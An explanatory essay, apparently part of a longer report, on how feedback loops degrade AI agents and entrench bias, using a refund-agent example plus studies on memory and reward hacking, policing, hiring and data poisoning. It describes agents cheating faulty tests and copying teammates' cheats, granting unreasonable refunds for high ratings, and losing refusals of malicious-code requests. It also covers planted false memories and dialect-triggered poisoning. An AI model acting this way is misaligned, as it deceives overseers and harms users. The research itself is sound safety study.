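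Reward hacking means earning a reward in a way that defeats its purpose. It is "in-context" here because the model picks up the trick from its input rather than from training. Pan and colleagues argued that tests on fixed sets of questions miss the effect because the model's answers never change what it sees next.

### How a bad lesson renews itself

Suppose the refund company freezes its agent's weights but lets it keep notes. A customer demands a refund for a parcel that the courier's tracking record shows as delivered. The agent proposes the refund, a tired reviewer approves it, and the software records a success in the notes. From that record, the model writes a lesson such as "when a customer complains about delivery, offer a refund". When another customer complains a week later, the software searches the notes for similar cases and adds the lesson to the model's input. The agent then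 proposes a refund without opening the tracking record. If the reviewer approves again, the software records a second success, and the model can draw the same lesson from it.

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, a different team from the one at Airbnb, write the agent's output as

$$y = \pi_\theta([x; M(x)])$$

where $x$ is the new task and $M(x)$ is the set of stored lessons that the software retrieves for it. The weights $\theta$ stay the same throughout. Feedback affects $y$ only through the memory $M$, because the rating of each task influences which lesson the model writes down.

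Deleting the bad lesson may not end the cycle. The company would still have the records of every refund that the agent proposed while following it, and the model could later read those records and write the lesson again. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, call this "error reproduction". They found that faulty lessons were associated with similar lessons later on, which is consistent with such a cycle but doesn't prove it. They also found that agents that stored only the raw records of their tasks had a higher success rate than agents that stored written rules in seven of nine combinations of model and benchmark. A design that wrote a fresh lesson for each task and then discarded it had the best result in seven of the nine. The tests didn't measure safety.

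Models tend to copy a stored record closely when the new task resembles the old one. Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, measured the effect of this copying by giving three agents the same starting memory and changing only the rule for adding to it. The "strict" rule stored only runs that matched the known right answer, a check that stood in for a careful human reviewer.

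| Agent's task | No new records | Every run stored | Only correct runs stored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering questions from health records | 16.9% | 13.0% | 38.9% |
| Planning a car's path | 40.5% | 32.5% | 50.9% |
| Identifying attacks on a network | 60.3% | 60.0% | 63.3% |

If a reviewer approves everything, strict storage becomes the same as storing every run (the middle column), where all three agents did worse than with no new records, although the third did so by only a fraction of a point. The health-records agent was right only 13% of the time when it stored every run, so about 87% of its stored runs were wrong. If a reviewer had caught wrong runs at the 13.6% rate of Anthropic's testers and mistakenly rejected 3% of the correct ones, about 86% of the stored runs would still have been wrong. A reviewer who caught 90% of the wrong runs would have cut that to 41%. The agents mostly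 ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, and a stronger model would make fewer mistakes to store.

### A coding agent that stopped refusing

Shao and colleagues looked for a different kind of damage, in which an agent gets better at its work but loses some of its caution. They gave a coding agent 50 problems from a standard set of software tasks, and over three rounds it wrote down strategies from its attempts. The agent ran on Qwen3-Coder-480B, a large open model, and the model's weights didn't change.

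The researchers then tested the agent on 160 requests for malicious code, such as viruses and ransomware. It refused 99.4% of them without the memory and 54.4% with it. The share that counted as successful attacks rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. The remaining quarter of the replies with the memory were neither refusals nor successful attacks.

The comparison has a weakness, because the prompt changed along with the memory. The original prompt said only that the model was a helpful coding assistant, while the later one added that it could use strategies from past successes to complete the current task. Shao and colleagues didn't test that instruction with an empty memory or with irrelevant notes, so their results don't show how much of the 45-point fall came from the lessons themselves. Wording clearly matters to some extent, because refusals rose to 66.9% when they told the model to treat its memories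 as references and decide for itself.

Another experiment tested whether agents would copy actions that had earned good ratings even when those actions were against the user's interest. Its 40 cases covered sales, customer service, medicine and finance. In each case, the agent saw six past experiences, three successes and three failures, and then had to answer a new request. In a medical case, a user had been shot, and Gemini 2.5 Pro offered reassurance and suggested deep breathing.

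With the memory, leading models of 2025, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, made such choices in more than 60% of cases, but no model did so without it. The average across the seven models was 71.8%, and it fell to 51.4% when the models were told to treat memories as references.

The researchers wrote these histories by hand, so the 40 cases show that models will follow a misleading record but not how often an agent would build one. The prompts also encouraged the behaviour. In the customer-service cases, the agent was called "CS-Optimizer-9000", and the prompt listed how often each action had succeeded. It defined success as a satisfaction score of at least 90, so an agent that pursued a high score was partly following its instructions.

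Shao and colleagues ran a simulated service desk for 100 rounds to see whether an agent could build such a history by itself. Language models played the customers and rated the replies, and the agent stored each rating. Every ten rounds, the researchers tested the agent on ten requests. Its safety was stable until about round 60 and then collapsed. The researchers found in the logs that, between rounds 50 and 60, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating for it. After that, it treated refunds as a way to get high ratings.

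The timing of the collapse is approximate because each check used only ten test requests. But memory could plausibly change an agent more abruptly than training does. One approval among thousands barely changes a model's weights, while a single stored success can dominate the agent's input whenever a similar request comes in.

### Harmless experience and harmful requests

Zhao and colleagues tested seven models for this loss of caution, and their experiments address some of the doubts about the coding agent. Their agents gained experience only from harmless tasks: 812 on simulated websites, such as shops and forums, and 269 in a simulated home. The researchers then gave the agents harmful instructions and recorded the attack success rate, which is the share of those instructions the agents carried out. The table shows this rate before and after the agents received workflows drawn from the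 harmless tasks.

| Model | 100 harmful browser tasks | 657 web safety tests | 269 household hazards |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37.0% → 50.0% | 56.9% → 63.6% | 21.2% → 29.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.0% → 23.0% | 34.6% → 37.7% | 30.1% → 39.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48.0% → 61.0% | 39.7% → 42.5% | 24.5% → 36.4% |
| Qwen3-235B | 39.0% → 53.0% | 45.9% → 51.1% | 25.3% → 28.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 62.0% → 76.0% | 51.8% → 54.2% | 20.1% → 27.9% |
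| Qwen3-14B | 62.0% → 73.0% | 56.2% → 58.1% | 20.4% → 29.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 65.0% → 77.0% | 56.6% → 58.4% | 15.6% → 21.2% |

All 21 rates rose. Some of the increases, such as Claude's six extra failures in 100 browser tasks, are small enough that each could be chance, but all 21 are unlikely to have risen by chance. The increases are much smaller than the coding agent's. None of these models is among the strongest of late 2026, so the size of the effect in current systems is uncertain.

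Long inputs can make models less reliable whatever they contain. To rule out length as the cause of the higher attack success rates, Zhao and colleagues took five models whose memory grew as they worked, removed the retrieved lessons and padded the system instructions to the same length. On the browser tasks, GPT-4o's attack success rate was 37% with no memory, 51% with lessons and 38% with padding. DeepSeek's rates were 48%, 64% and 49%. For all five models on both the browser and household tests, lessons raised the rate, while padding changed it by no more than about three percentage points.

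The control shows that the content of the added text matters, not just its length, but it doesn't show which part is responsible. A comparison with lessons about when to stop, or with lessons on unrelated subjects, would narrow this down. Retrieving more lessons for each task also made the agents less safe, although each lesson was harmless.

### Lessons about acting, not about refraining

Zhao and colleagues attribute the decline to the lessons all coming from tasks in which finishing was the right thing to do, so they covered how to act but not when to refuse. In one household case, the instruction was to turn on a candle and put it in a cabinet. The agent's three lessons were to activate key components such as lighting, to find and move the objects it needed, and to break a task into steps. It explained how each lesson applied, then planned to light the candle and put it in the cabinet.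 None of the lessons was false, and all would have helped with most household jobs.

Three annotators reviewed cases where adding the lessons turned a safe response into an unsafe one, and chose the main cause of each. For every model, at least 82% of these cases on browser tasks involved lessons that encouraged action. Some of these lessons described steps that are dangerous only in certain settings, such as lighting something, and others described ordinary routines, such as opening a cupboard and putting an object inside.

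In other cases, the lesson had just helped the agent produce a plan in the right format. This was the main cause in 18% to 39% of the household cases, depending on the model. Without memory, the agent in those cases had failed to carry out a harmful instruction because it couldn't lay out a valid plan, not because it recognised the danger. Part of the rise in attack success therefore comes from greater competence rather than less willingness to refuse. This is still a safety problem for anyone relying on the agent to fail.

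Approval systems are likely to produce the same imbalance, because the agent's memory records a success for each approved refund but nothing when the agent rightly proposes none. Even if every approval were correct, the memory would contain many examples of refunds and few or no examples of good reasons to withhold one.

Zhao and colleagues tested whether storing refusals would help by adding experience from 50 harmful tasks to the experience from harmless ones. Attack success rose further when the agents stored records of carrying out the harmful tasks. It rose much less when they stored refusals, but the agents also began to refuse reasonable requests and so completed fewer harmless tasks. In the household tests, storing both kinds of record gave results in between.

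At the refund company, notes about rejected claims could stop the agent from paying fraudsters but also make it turn away customers with good claims. The agents in the experiments copied "refuse" from their memory much as they had copied "act" before. A more useful note might record the reason for a refusal, such as a tracking record that shows delivery, but the experiments didn't compare notes with and without reasons.

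The change persisted with more experience. In the longest run, a Qwen3-32B agent worked through more than 800 harmless tasks, and its attack success rate on the web safety tests rose from about 52% to just over 55%. The rise was slow, but the rate never returned to its starting level.

### A teammate's cheat

Agents that work in teams can pick up habits from one another's work as well as from their own. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, counting each working session as an agent. Each task was a programming problem with one test that expected the wrong answer, so a correct program always failed it. The instructions forbade agents to tamper with the tests or write code aimed at particular test inputs. An agent could act honestly, by submitting correct code that failed or by stopping to report the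 problem, or it could cheat by writing code that returned the wrong answer the test expected.

Before submitting, agents in a team could open a file that showed their teammates' code from the previous round. The software marked code as accepted if it passed the visible tests and as rejected if it didn't. Most experiments used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna.

Among agents working alone, 7% cheated, compared with 94% of those who saw a teammate's accepted cheat. But 33% of agents in teams cheated in the first round, when the file was still empty. Vaid traced this to one sentence in the team instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Lone agents given that sentence cheated in 30 of 68 cases, compared with 4 of 68 for team agents whose instructions omitted it. The cleanest measure of an accepted cheat's effect therefore comes from an experiment that varied only the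 number of accepted cheats in the file. Going from none to one raised cheating from 44% to 96% for GPT-5.6 Luna and from 9% to 86% for GPT-4.1.

Rejecting a cheat did not reliably stop later agents from copying it. In one experiment, an AI reviewer read the code and rejected 171 of 172 cheats. The next agent in each case saw the cheat with the reviewer's verdict beside it, and 59 of 172 (34%) still cheated. In another experiment, agents read in the file that an audit had reversed the cheat's acceptance and penalised the agent responsible, which lowered copying from 96% to 68%.

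Two explanations are plausible, and both probably contribute. One is that agents treat an "accepted" label as permission, and they often cited the label in their written reasoning. The other is that the cheat shows agents how to pass the test, which no honest program in the file can do, and labeling it "rejected" doesn't hide the method. A company that catches a bad action but stores the full record where other agents can read it may be spreading the method. Vaid didn't test whether removing rejected cheats from the file would stop this.

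A warning from an honest teammate worked much better if it came before the system had accepted the cheat. After a warning, 20% of agents cheated when the cheat had no label, compared with 82% when the file showed it as accepted. A rubber-stamped approval could therefore make later objections from careful agents far less effective.

The habit didn't always last. When agents started a new problem in the same conversation with an empty file, 70% cheated if they had seen an accepted cheat, compared with 32% if they hadn't. But when a fresh agent took over with only the first one's written notes, the figures were 39% and 32%, a gap that chance could explain. So, unlike the results on refusals, this experiment gives little evidence that cheating passes from task to task through memory. Vaid leaves open whether an accepted cheat would do lasting harm if it entered a long-term memory or a training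 set.

Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the unlabelled code of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Without warnings from honest agents, the share of agents that cheated on the first problem rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. On the second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

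Unlike the other models, Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

### When copying fades and when it grows

In ordinary work, honest solutions usually can pass, and this should slow the spread of cheating. Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, worked out when a cheat dies out. Suppose a small share $x$ of the accepted programs that agents pass on are cheats. An agent that sees $k$ of these programs has a chance of about $kx$ of seeing a cheat. If it sees one, it produces a passing cheat of its own with probability $\theta_1$. Without a cheat in view, it solves the task honestly with probability $u_0$. The share of cheats among the next batch of accepted programs is then about

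$$x_{\text{next}} \approx \frac{k\,\theta_1}{u_0}\,x = \mathcal{R}\,x$$

Cheating declines if $\mathcal{R}$ is below 1 and grows if it is above 1. Suppose each agent sees five programs and copies a cheat 10% of the time. On easy tasks, where 90% of honest attempts succeed, $\mathcal{R}$ is 0.56, and cheats fall from 2% of accepted work to 1.1% in the next round. On hard tasks, where only 40% succeed, $\mathcal{R}$ is 1.25, and cheats rise from 2% to 2.5%. The formula assumes that no agent invents the cheat on its own and that cheats are still rare.

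In Vaid's problems, a correct program can never pass, so $u_0$ is zero and every accepted program is a cheat. The problems are therefore a good test of whether agents will copy cheats, but a poor guide to how far a cheat would spread in a normal project, where some accepted work is honest.

To test whether models copy cheating, Hu and colleagues first trained small models until they cheated. One learned to add a settings file that made the testing software report failures as passes. They then showed its accepted programs to other models, which had to solve different tasks. With ten examples, Claude Opus 4.7 cheated in 84.9% of its submissions, Gemini 3.1 Pro in 76.5%, Claude Opus 5 in 17.4% and GPT-5.5 in 0.4%. Cheating also spread through a shared memory of past submissions and through written plans that contained no finished code.

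A low cheating rate on the first attempt could be misleading. When GPT-5.5 failed a task and received the error messages, it then cheated in 24.9% of cases. Along some chains of agents, comments that justified the cheat became more common and more persuasive. When the code included such comments, the estimated $\mathcal{R}$ for Gemini 3.1 Pro on hard tasks rose above 1.

The two studies had opposite results, which is a reason not to rank models on a single test. Hu and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.7 readily copied cheats and that GPT-5.5 hardly did on a first attempt. Vaid found that every OpenAI model tested copied them and Claude Opus 5.5 did not. The studies used different model versions and different kinds of cheat, and either difference could explain the reversal.

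A team can also reward a cheating agent even if no other agent copies it. Hu and colleagues set up managing agents that looked at four coders' past results and assigned each task to one of them. Several managers chose the cheating coder more often than an honest version of the same model because its test results looked better. Each extra assignment adds more of the cheating coder's work to the shared record, where other agents can read it.

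Outside experiments, undesired behaviour appears to have spread through a swarm of agents that could read a shared message board, according to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*. One OpenAI agent's reasoning showed it using exploits that others had suggested. The strength of the effect is unclear, because an agent was unlikely to find the board unless it was already looking for ways to cheat.

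### Planted memories

An attacker can try to put a false record directly into memory, bypassing ratings and approvals. In *MemoryGraft* (2025), fake records of successful work reached an agent's memory through ordinary-looking documentation. A small number of them made up a large share of what the agent retrieved for related tasks, and it began to take shortcuts such as skipping validation. The change lasted until someone cleaned or rebuilt the memory. The attack exploits the same tendency to imitate past success that Xiong and colleagues measured.

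*Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) also tested false memories about the user, using documents and web pages designed to make an assistant store an invented fact about them. The assistant stored it up to 99.8% of the time with GPT-5.5 and 95% with Kimi-K2.6. When the software retrieved the false memory in a later conversation, the agent did what the attacker wanted 60% to 89% of the time, depending on the model.

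These percentages describe separate steps, and an attack has to succeed at all of them. Its overall chance of success is

$$P(\text{stored}) \times P(\text{retrieved} \mid \text{stored}) \times P(\text{acted on} \mid \text{retrieved})$$

If an assistant stores the memory 95% of the time, retrieves it in 20% of later conversations and acts on it in 75% of those, the attack works in about 14% of later conversations. Once the memory is stored, the attack has about an 80% chance of succeeding at least once in ten conversations, assuming they are independent. The attacker doesn't have to be present for any of them, and the reviewer who approves the resulting action may see nothing linking it to a web page the agent read weeks before.

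## How feedback loops harden bias

A bias is a systematic error that affects a particular group of people or kind of case. An agent can acquire one from a prejudiced reviewer, a poisoned example or a few unlucky cases. Selective feedback can then preserve it, because an agent that stops taking an action also stops receiving the feedback that could show the action was right.

### A fraud rate that nobody checks

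Suppose the refund agent estimates a fraud rate for each postal district and refuses every claim from a district where the estimate is above 10%. For one district the estimate is 12%, but the true rate is 4%. The company finds out whether a claim was honest only after paying it, when the courier finishes an investigation. Since the agent refuses every claim from this district, none are investigated, and the estimate stays at 12% no matter how many honest customers file claims.

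This can happen without anyone being prejudiced. If a district's true fraud rate is 4%, its first 25 claims will include three or more frauds about 8% of the time, giving an observed rate of at least 12%. Among 100 such districts, the agent would shut out seven or eight by chance.

The opposite mistake corrects itself. If the agent put the fraud rate at 4% when it was 12%, it would keep paying claims, and investigations would soon reveal the frauds. Overestimates of fraud therefore last longer than underestimates, even if the agent starts with equal numbers of both.

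### What 100 random claims would reveal

The company could test the estimate by paying 100 randomly chosen claims from the district. At the true rate it should expect four frauds, and about 96% of such trials would find between one and eight. If the trial found four, the 95% confidence interval for the fraud rate would run from 1.1% to 9.9%, which excludes 12% and, narrowly, the 10% threshold. With five frauds the interval would reach 11.3%, so the company might want more cases. The chance of finding five or more is 37%.

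At £40 a claim, four frauds would cost £160. If the agent's estimate is right, the company should expect 12 frauds, costing £480. But the trial also pays people who are owed money. A 10% threshold implies that the company would accept one fraud in order to pay nine honest claims, so it values each honest payment at about £4.44. Counting that value, the trial gains about £267 if the true fraud rate is 4% and loses about £89 if it is 12%, before the cost of the investigations.

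How far the trial moves the estimate depends on how many old records the agent combines it with. If the 12% came from 25 claims, adding four frauds in 100 lowers it to 5.6%. But if it came from 1,000 claims during a wave of fraud that has since ended, the new estimate is 11.3%, and the agent goes on refusing. With $n$ random claims at the true rate, the estimate falls below the threshold when

$$\frac{120 + 0.04n}{1000 + n} < 0.10$$

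which takes about 334 claims. The claims also have to be random. If a reviewer picked the ones that looked honest, the trial would measure fraud only among claims that look honest.

### Missing outcomes and changed outcomes

Statisticians call this the selective-labels problem, in which a decision about a case determines whether anyone observes its true outcome. In lending, for example, nobody finds out whether a rejected applicant would have repaid. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) points out that a model trained on the observed outcomes learns only about people whom someone had already approved, a narrower group than its users want to know about. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists research on the same problem in medical testing, child welfare, hiring, policing and content moderation.

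Two methods can reduce the problem without a random trial. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (Chen, Li and Mao, 2023) uses the differences between decision-makers. If cases reach strict and lenient loan officers more or less at random, the lenient officers' approvals show what happens to applicants whom the strict ones would have refused. This evidence disappears when a single agent makes every decision. The 2018 paper instead treats cases that experts consistently judge the same way as if the experts were right. This works if the experts are right, but it would preserve any prejudice they share.

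A related problem is performative prediction, in which a prediction changes the outcome it is about. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) gives the example of a platform that predicts a visitor will like a video and displays it prominently, which makes a click more likely. A prediction can also make itself wrong, as when a traffic service reports a clear road and drivers fill it.

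So far in the refund example, only the company's view of its customers has changed. But suppose the district produces 1,000 claims a month, 40 of them fraudulent, and 667 of the 960 honest claimants stop filing. The fraud rate among the remaining claims rises from 4% to 12%. A random trial would now confirm the agent's estimate, but only because the agent's refusals drove honest claimants away.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call a model performatively stable if it is the best fit to the data that its own use produces:

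$$\theta_{PS} \in \arg\min_{\theta}\; \text{Risk}\bigl(\theta, \mathcal{D}(\theta_{PS})\bigr)$$

Here $\mathcal{D}(\theta_{PS})$ is the data that appears once the model with weights $\theta_{PS}$ is in use, and risk means average error on that data. Retraining a stable model on fresh data does not change it. Under certain mathematical conditions, including that the data respond only weakly to the model, repeated retraining will reach a stable point. But Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare such points to echo chambers, because a different model might do much better and the data would not show it. An agent that stops changing after several updates may therefore have found a good policy or merely a self-confirming one.

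### The urn model of predictive policing

A harsh estimate cuts off a refund agent's evidence, but in policing it produces more evidence, all of it from the area already under suspicion. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) represents this process with a simple model, an urn of coloured balls.

One officer covers two areas, A and B, and the urn holds one ball for each recorded crime, coloured by area. Each day the officer draws a ball, goes to that area and returns the ball to the urn. If the officer discovers a crime there, the urn gains another ball of the same colour. With $n_A$ and $n_B$ balls in the urn and chances $\lambda_A$ and $\lambda_B$ of discovering a crime on a visit, the next ball added is from A with probability

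$$\frac{n_A\lambda_A}{n_A\lambda_A + n_B\lambda_B}$$

A fair comparison would give $\lambda_A/(\lambda_A+\lambda_B)$. The extra factors $n_A$ and $n_B$ appear because the officer goes more often to places with more recorded crime, and so finds more crime there.

If the two areas have equal crime rates, the urn's long-run share of A balls is a random draw from a distribution that depends only on the starting numbers, so the urn doesn't correct itself toward an even split. The researchers' Oakland data, for example, start with 609 past incidents in one area and 379 in another. Even if crime in the two areas were equal, the urn would send the officer to the first area about 62% of the time in the long run.

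If the rates differ at all, the share of visits going to the area with the higher rate approaches 100% in the long run. This happens even if the chance of discovering a crime is 10% in A and 11% in B, but it takes a very long time. On average, B's count grows as the 1.1th power of A's, so from an even start A's count would have to grow about 3.5 billionfold before B held 90% of the balls. For rates this close, the starting records and early luck matter far more in practice than the one-point difference.

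When crime rates differ more, the area with more crime can come to receive nearly all the visits within years, especially if the system forgets old records. Ensign and colleagues simulated the two Oakland areas with estimates of 3.69 and 2.82 drug incidents a day. To model forgetting, they gave each ball in the urn a 1% chance of disappearing after each round. Allocating visits in proportion to crime would send 57% of them to the first area, but over 1,000 simulated days that area's share moved towards 100%.

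Residents' crime reports don't depend on where the officer went, so they weaken the loop. Giving reported and discovered crimes equal weight in the researchers' formula brings the first area's share to about 60%, close to the correct 57%. But this result assumes residents everywhere report crime at its true rate, and Ensign and colleagues cite considerable evidence that they don't.

Their correction discards discovered crimes in proportion to how often the officer visits. If the officer goes to A 90% of the time, the system discards 90% of the crimes discovered in A and 10% of those discovered in B. The chance of adding a ball is $0.9 \times \lambda_A \times 0.1$ for A and $0.1 \times \lambda_B \times 0.9$ for B. The visit rates cancel, so the mix of balls in the urn approaches the true ratio of $\lambda_A$ to $\lambda_B$. The researchers also applied the correction to a simulation of PredPol,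 a commercial policing system whose allocations had swung widely from run to run. With the correction, the allocations fluctuated around the right share.

The method needs at least a few visits to every area. It could correct the refund agent's records if the agent paid 10% of claims from the suspect district, but not if the agent paid none, because there would be no records to correct.

### Language models that invent group differences

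People form false stereotypes in a similar way. *Globally Inaccurate Stereotypes Can Result From Locally Adaptive Exploration* (Bai, Fiske and Griffiths, 2022) argues that people can come to see differences between identical groups just by repeating choices that worked. In *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025; not the team behind the BenchDoor attacks), language models played a hiring game from this line of research.

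In each of 40 rounds, the model filled a job with one of four candidates, one from each of four invented groups. It then learned whether that person had succeeded, but not how the other three would have done. Every candidate had a 90% chance of success at every job. The researchers measured how concentrated each group was in particular kinds of job, on a scale from 0 (spread evenly over four kinds) to 2 (each group confined to one kind). Random hiring scored 0.25 and human players 0.84. The leading models of the time averaged 1.39, and OpenAI's o3 scored 1.83.

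The jobs each group ended up in mostly changed from run to run, so the sorting more likely came from chance early successes than from associations the models learned in training. Newer and larger models sorted the groups more strictly than older and smaller ones.

When everyone succeeds 90% of the time, a model loses no reward by repeating a successful choice, so the models were not playing badly. The harm falls only on the groups that a model stops considering for certain jobs. Lowering the success rate to 10% made most models explore more, though not reliably. The most dependable remedy was to tell the model to aim for diversity as well as successful hires, which changes the objective instead of relying on feedback to correct the bias.

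Labels can make the problem worse. In *Semantic Bandits*, Austin, Suleman and Cheung (2026) found that language models explore less when the names of their options suggest which is better. This helps when the suggestion is right but badly hurts performance when it is wrong. If the refund company's software marked a district "high risk", the agent might stop paying claims there on even less evidence.

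### When the reviewer learns the bias

A human reviewer could break the loop by disagreeing with the agent, but only if the agent hasn't influenced the reviewer's judgement. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) traces a small bias from people to an AI and then to other people.

Fifty participants each saw 100 groups of 12 faces, for half a second at a time, and judged whether the faces were on average more sad or more happy. Exactly half the groups were sadder, but people answered "more sad" 53% of the time. The researchers trained an image-recognition model on these 5,000 judgements, and it answered "more sad" for 65% of new groups.

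To find out why the bias grew, they trained the model on other sets of labels. In the table, bias is how far the share of "more sad" answers was above 50%, in percentage points.

| Labels used for training | Accuracy of the labels | Bias in the labels | Bias in the trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct labels | 100% | 0 | 1 |
| Correct labels with 3% switched to "sad" | 97% | 3 | 3 |
| People's judgements | 63% | 3 | 15 |
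| Random labels with a slight tilt to "sad" | 50% | 3 | 50 |

When the labels contain no information about the faces, the best prediction is the more common answer, so a model that answers "sad" every time is correct about 53% of the time. Noise in the labels weakens the real signal but leaves the bias. If tired reviewers approve or reject refunds almost at random but are slightly harder on one district, an agent trained on their verdicts could turn that slight tendency into a rule.

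Glickman and Sharot then had 50 new people judge faces alongside the biased model. On each trial, participants gave their own answer, saw the model's and could change theirs. When the model disagreed, they switched 33% of the time, compared with 11% for people who saw another person's answer. The share of "more sad" responses among their first answers, given before they saw the model's, also rose from 49.9% before they worked with the model to 61.4% in the last block of trials. Participants who worked with other people's answers showed no such change.

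The same paper tested Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator. When asked for pictures of a financial manager, it produced White men 85% of the time. After seeing these pictures, participants chose a White man as the most likely financial manager in 38% of trials, up from 32% before. In a control group that saw abstract patterns, the figure hardly changed.

Glickman and Sharot call this a feedback loop, but they didn't train another model on the second group's judgements. Their experiment followed bias from people to AI and back to people. It doesn't show whether the bias would keep growing in later rounds or how long it would last after people stopped using the model.

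Hiring is closer to an approval job. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), a study led from the University of Washington, Wilson, Sim and colleagues asked 528 people to choose three of five candidates for a job within four minutes. Two candidates were qualified White men, two were equally qualified men who were both Black, both Asian or both Hispanic, and the fifth was unqualified. Because people had to pick three, they normally chose more candidates from one racial group than the other. The recommendations came from a simulated AI. The researchers controlled its bias and took the moderate levels from tests of real language models. The results below are for high-status jobs.

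| Simulated AI | Recommendations favouring White candidates | People's choices favouring White candidates |
|---|---|---|
| No recommendation | – | 49% |
| Unbiased | 50% | 49% |
| Moderately biased towards White candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Severely biased towards White candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Moderately biased against White candidates | 26% | 25% |
| Severely biased against White candidates | 0% | 9% |

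People treated the groups about equally unless they had a biased AI, in which case they nearly reproduced its bias, whichever group it favored. In a press release quoted by HR Dive, Wilson said, "Unless bias is obvious, people were perfectly willing to accept the AI's biases." But the figures suggest that even obvious bias met little resistance. Some participants followed the recommendations even though they rated them as poor.

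The participants came from an online research service and were not professional recruiters, and the hiring decisions weren't real. The four main candidates were also equally good, so following the AI never meant choosing a worse one. The experiment is strong evidence that a recommendation can decide close cases, but weaker evidence about cases where one candidate is plainly better.

### Why an influenced sign-off is not a second opinion

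Return to the district with a true fraud rate of 4%, where the agent recommends refusing every claim. Suppose a reviewer who reads the claims independently would reject 90% of the fraudulent ones and 10% of the honest ones. This reviewer agrees with the agent on only 13% of claims:

$$0.04 \times 0.9 + 0.96 \times 0.1 = 0.132$$

Now suppose automation bias leads the reviewer to accept the agent's recommendation without question in 80% of cases. The reviewer then rejects 98% of fraudulent claims and 82% of honest ones, and agrees with the agent 83% of the time.

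The reviewer now agrees with the agent more often, but that agreement is much weaker evidence of fraud. The independent reviewer is nine times as likely to reject a fraudulent claim as an honest one, so a rejection raises the probability of fraud from 4% to 27%. The influenced reviewer is only 1.2 times as likely, so a rejection raises it to just 4.7%. If the software counts each agreed rejection as a confirmed fraud, the district's recorded fraud rate rises from 12% to 83%, and the next version of the agent learns from the agent's own recommendations, recorded as the reviewer's decisions.

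In this example, the reviewer's own reading is still sound in the other 20% of cases. Glickman and Sharot's result is more worrying because their participants' first answers had also shifted. Hiding the recommendation until the reviewer has decided would prevent direct copying, but a reviewer who had worked with the biased agent for months might still make the same mistakes as the agent.

### Planting a bias through dialect

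An attacker can deliberately make a model biased against a group, using the group's way of writing as the trigger. In *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?*, Abbas, Awad and Tajeddine (2025) wrote prompts in African American Vernacular English and paired them with replies based on racist stereotypes. They mixed between 4 and 200 of these examples into ordinary training data for small Llama models. They then asked the models the same questions in the dialect and in standard American English, and used an automatic classifier to score the replies for toxicity.

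| Poisoned examples | Ordinary examples | 1-billion-parameter model: dialect / standard | 3-billion-parameter model: dialect / standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4,000 | 0.6 / 0.3 | 5.3 / 0.8 |
| 4 | 3,800 | 1.0 / 0.04 | 1.8 / 1.7 |
| 40 | 3,960 | 8.0 / 1.8 | 3.4 / 1.2 |
| 200 | 3,996 | 23.8 / 11.5 | 35.1 / 4.5 |
| 50 | 15,000 | 1.0 / 0.6 | 16.6 / 0.4 |
| 100 | 15,000 | 4.4 / 0.6 | 1.5 / 0.5 |
| 200 | 15,000 | 66.1 / 7.4 | 2.4 / 1.8 |

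The highest scores are alarming, and the dialect prompts received more toxic replies in every row, but the pattern is erratic. In the larger model, 50 poisoned examples did far more damage than 200 mixed into the same amount of ordinary data, and with four, the model appeared less toxic towards dialect speakers than with none. The smaller model is much worse in the bottom row, although Abbas and colleagues conclude that larger models are more vulnerable. The results show that a small amount of poison can produce a large bias against one dialect, but not how much it takes or which models are safest.

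The toxicity classifier also missed some of the harm. GPT-4o, which the researchers used as a second judge, found stereotypes in politely worded replies that had low toxicity scores.

The attacker in this study supplied whole training examples, not ratings, and nobody kept training the models on users' reactions. In a live product, people who received such replies might give them bad ratings, which would counteract the poison. Or they might stop using the product, and then most of the feedback would come from people whom the model treated well.

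### Bias in a deployed hiring system

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) is the largest recent study of a system in real use. It covers about 4.2 million applications to 156 employers between 2018 and 2022, all screened by the hiring company pymetrics. Applicants played online games that measured traits such as willingness to take risks and speed of thought. For each job, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish at least 50 of the employer's current staff from random people in pymetrics's own database, then used the model to recommend applicants.

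This is a form of the selective labels problem. The examples of good workers come from current staff, so they leave out people whom the employer wrongly turned away.

American regulators can find adverse impact when one group's selection rate is below four-fifths of the most-selected group's. Across all applications, pymetrics recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of White applicants, a ratio of 0.90, which is above that threshold. Although pymetrics tried to remove bias from each model, about 11% of individual positions showed adverse impact against Black applicants, and those positions received 26% of Black applicants' applications. This doesn't show up in the pooled ratio. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026), a summary by the same researchers, equal recommendation rates would have advanced 40,000 more applications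 from Black and Asian candidates.

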